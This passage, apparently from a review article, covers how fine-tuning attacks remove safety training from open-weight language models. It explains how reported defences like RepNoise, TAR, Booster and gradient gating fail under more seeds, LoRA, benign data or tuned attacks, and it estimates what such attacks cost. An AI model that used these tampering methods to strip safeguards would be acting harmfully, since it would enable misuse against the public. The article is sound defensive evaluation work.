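| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one random seed, one dataset and one training objective. They repeated the same 9,000 examples, so the experiment shows the effect of more steps rather than more varied data. It also leaves out nine of the fifteen methods in their survey, including RepNoise, TAR and SEAM. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, and the researchers adapted it to refusals, so its failure is weaker evidence about the original method.

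Most of these limits don't weaken the evidence that the other defences failed, since a real attacker could try more seeds and more data. They do leave doubt about the exception, VAA on Zephyr, which held for 3,375 steps but may not hold for 10,000.

### How to read a curve of damage against training steps

A defence can slow the rise in harmfulness, lower the level it finally reaches, or both. If t(h) is the number of steps an attack needs to reach harmfulness h, the slowdown is:

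delay factor = t_defended(h) / t_undefended(h)

Suppose an undefended model reaches 0.4 after 100 steps and a hardened one after 400, and both end at 0.52. The delay factor is 4 and the final difference is zero. If a researcher had stopped both attacks at step 200, the defence would have looked excellent, but most attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice that Carlini and colleagues gave in 2019 for attacks on inputs, which is to plot success against the number of attack steps and check that doubling the steps doesn't increase it.

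The horizontal axis of such a plot is usually logarithmic, which makes the defence look longer-lasting than it is. On an axis from 1 to 3,375 steps, the halfway point is step 58, so a line that stays flat across the left half of the chart means the defence held for less than 2% of the attack's steps.

The early part of the curve also depends on the attacker's learning-rate schedule. In these experiments, the learning rate started at zero and took 337 steps to reach its peak, so even an undefended model changed slowly at first. An attack planned to last only 100 steps could have done more by step 100 than these longer attacks did.

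Harmfulness scores alone can mislead in either direction, because the attacker also needs a capable model. VAA on Qwen3 ended with a capability of 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the final model was nearly useless. But its harmfulness had peaked at 0.363 earlier in the attack, and an attacker can keep the best version. Vaccine failed more clearly on Llama-2, where the attacked model became both more harmful and more capable.

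With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell by only 0.073. This loss of capability is a real drawback for the attacker, but it is far short of the collapse that the method aims for.

### How small changes in a test overturn its result

Tamirisa and colleagues concluded in 2024 that TAR was the first method to stay robust under the rigorous attacks they considered. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise on the models published by each method's developers. They found that the results depended heavily on minor choices in how the tests were run.

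The first such choice was the order of the attacker's data. The original RepNoise test didn't shuffle the data, so repeating it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. At the two higher of three learning rates, the most successful attack made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The published figures were accurate, but they showed only one of a wide range of possible results.

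TAR had the same problem. Its paper reported that two of three attacks on its biology safeguard failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on hazardous questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before hardening. An attacker needs only one good run, so the single seed in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments probably makes the defences look better than they are.

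Averages can hide a failure even when the tests include it. TAR's main results were averages over 28 attacks, most of which were the same kind of fine-tuning with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and those broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25%, the level of guessing, and two restored it to 65%, the average would be 28%, which looks like nearly complete protection.

Scores also depended on the format of the test questions. An early version of the TAR model did no better than guessing on questions in the standard format but scored above 45% when they were formatted as a chat, so it had evidently kept much of the knowledge they tested.

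Training on unrelated data also restored harmful capabilities. The RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions after training on only 100 harmless examples. The TAR model regained much of its hazardous biology knowledge from text that its developers had meant it to keep learning from. Harmless data can't teach a model facts that aren't in the data, so the hardening must have suppressed the information rather than removed it.

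Qi and colleagues also traced part of TAR's remaining effect to unstable training in the attacker's first few steps. If so, TAR is a fragile safeguard, because it works mainly by disrupting one way of training the model and attackers can choose others.

### Searching for the strongest attack

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to take these choices away from the person testing a defence. For every combination of model and attack, a program tries 40 settings and keeps the most harmful result that leaves the model useful:

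max over settings a of H(a(θ)), subject to C(a(θ)) ≥ 0.9 × C(θ)

Here θ is the released model and a(θ) is the model after the attack. H measures harmfulness on the same 0-to-1 scale that Zloczower and colleagues used, and C is the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The constraint rejects any attack that makes the model lose more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. Without it, the search would sometimes choose attacks that badly damage the model's general abilities. One unconstrained attack cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%.

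Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of attack to 21 models, five of them hardened. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR did best of the hardened models, with a worst result 0.12 lower than that of the same model undefended. But before any attack it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The 10% limit excludes this loss because it is measured only against the same model before the attack.

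Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models themselves. In the malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, models defended with Booster, SDD and two other methods ended within 0.04 of the undefended model on average. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two models. Defences may fail when another team tests them because the settings are wrong, so they also tuned Booster and a version of TAR.

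The tuning used a much weaker attack, of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful examples. It lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But under the full-strength attack, all the tuned defences still ended with harmfulness of 0.82 or higher.

This helps to explain why developers and outside testers disagree so widely. Hossain and colleagues, citing the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple, well-known attacks without any fine-tuning also often succeeded against two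 of these defences.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

If hardening mostly suppresses what a model knows, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents. The stricter filter removed all of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The other filter used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

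They then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models hardened after training. They also passed the test with harmless data that RepNoise and TAR had failed. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, but it quickly undid the protection of the models hardened after training.

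O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data. It seems not to work for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Other researchers had filtered toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack.

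Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Hardening them after training helped, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The models were also small, hadn't been trained as chatbots, and were tested on questions rather than real tasks.

The later paper *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes what the 10,000 steps mean. It reports that changing an unfiltered model's parameterisation, the way its weights combine to produce its outputs, can easily give it the same apparent resistance.

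A one-number model shows why this could happen. Suppose the model multiplies its input by w, and the developer stores w as 0.1 × v. This changes neither the model's outputs nor what it knows. But the gradient for v is a tenth of the gradient for w, and any change in v changes w by only a tenth as much. A plain gradient step with the same learning rate therefore moves w a hundredth as far, and the attack takes about a hundred times as many steps.

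The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance once parameterisation is taken into account. It also argues that leaving out a harmful dataset doesn't limit what the model can transfer from related knowledge, such as ordinary biology. This is a serious objection to treating the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands as proof that it lacks hazardous knowledge. It is a weaker objection to filtering itself, because the filtered models started with much less of that knowledge and an attacker still has to find material to teach it.

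### Blocking the gradients of harmful examples

Another approach tries to make the number of steps irrelevant. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, add a gate after the model's last layer that decides which training examples may change the layers before it. For an example with activations h, the gate computes:

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

The developer builds the fixed matrix W from known harmful examples, so that hW is close to zero for each of them. If r(h) is at or below a threshold τ, the gate sets the gradient to zero, so the example does not update the earlier layers. A second component cancels the gate's effect on the output, so the released model gives the same answers as before.

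This protection wouldn't wear off gradually, because even a thousand training steps don't change a model if the gradient is zero. In tests with two models and three sets of harmful examples, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled) was the same before and after the attack. For Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails, it stayed at 3.5%, while the same attack raised it to 78% without a defence and to 43.5% with Booster.

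These figures depend on strict conditions. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker with a single GPU and about 100 harmful examples, all covered by the developer's collection. In two of the three datasets, the attacker trained on the same examples the developer had used to build the gate. The gate blocked every harmful gradient, so the success rate was almost certain to stay the same. The tests confirm that the gate works as designed, but they provide little evidence about harmful data that the developer didn't anticipate.

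The gate must also stay in place. Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass or retrain it. They describe their setting as a partially protected release, in which the developer somehow secures one component and publishes the rest. That is a large assumption for a fully open model. They suggest merging the gate's companion component with a neighbouring layer to make removal harder, but have tried this only in a preliminary form.

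The method is difficult to extend to more harmful data. Its exact form could cover only 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset, while Zloczower and colleagues' attacker had 9,000. An approximate form could use 500, but then blocked up to 40% of harmless examples, even with a threshold that let 5% of the harmful ones through. In the main BeaverTails tests, the gate blocked 21% of harmless examples for one model and 31% for the other, so people with legitimate uses would lose part of their training data.

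Training on data that the gate doesn't block can also shift the activations it relies on. When Huang and colleagues continued training on data unlike their reference set, the gate kept working if the updates were small, but at the highest learning rate they tried, it stopped blocking harmful examples altogether.

### What a delay is worth

A defence that only slows an attacker could still be useful if the delay is expensive. A rough formula for the attacker's bill is:

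cost = F + d × n + c × T

F is the cost of equipment and expertise, n is the number of distinct harmful examples, d is the price of each example, T is the number of training steps, and c is the price of each step. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $100 for 10,000 steps, or one cent a step. At that rate, a defence that lengthens an attack from 300 steps to 3,000 adds $27 to its cost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly notes that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

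O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own result. They argue that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to run thousands. They are more hopeful that the cost of data will deter attackers. The hazardous-knowledge documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. Filtering raises d × n if it forces an attacker to teach a model the subject from scratch, whereas a method that only slows training raises c × T. Nobody has measured how good an attacker's data would have to be, so the size of this barrier is uncertain.

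Qi and colleagues compare hardened models with burglary-resistant safes. One standard rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, and buyers find that useful even though every such safe can be opened. The delay matters to a safe's owner because a guard may arrive in that time. Open-weight models have no equivalent of the guard, because nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded. The first person to break a model's safeguards can also publish the result, so others don't have to repeat the work.

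Delay helps more against people who aren't trying very hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Others weaken safeguards by accident while training a model for an ordinary purpose. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning raised the average harmfulness of undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.35, and a defence called CRL reduced this to 0.26. Under malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.
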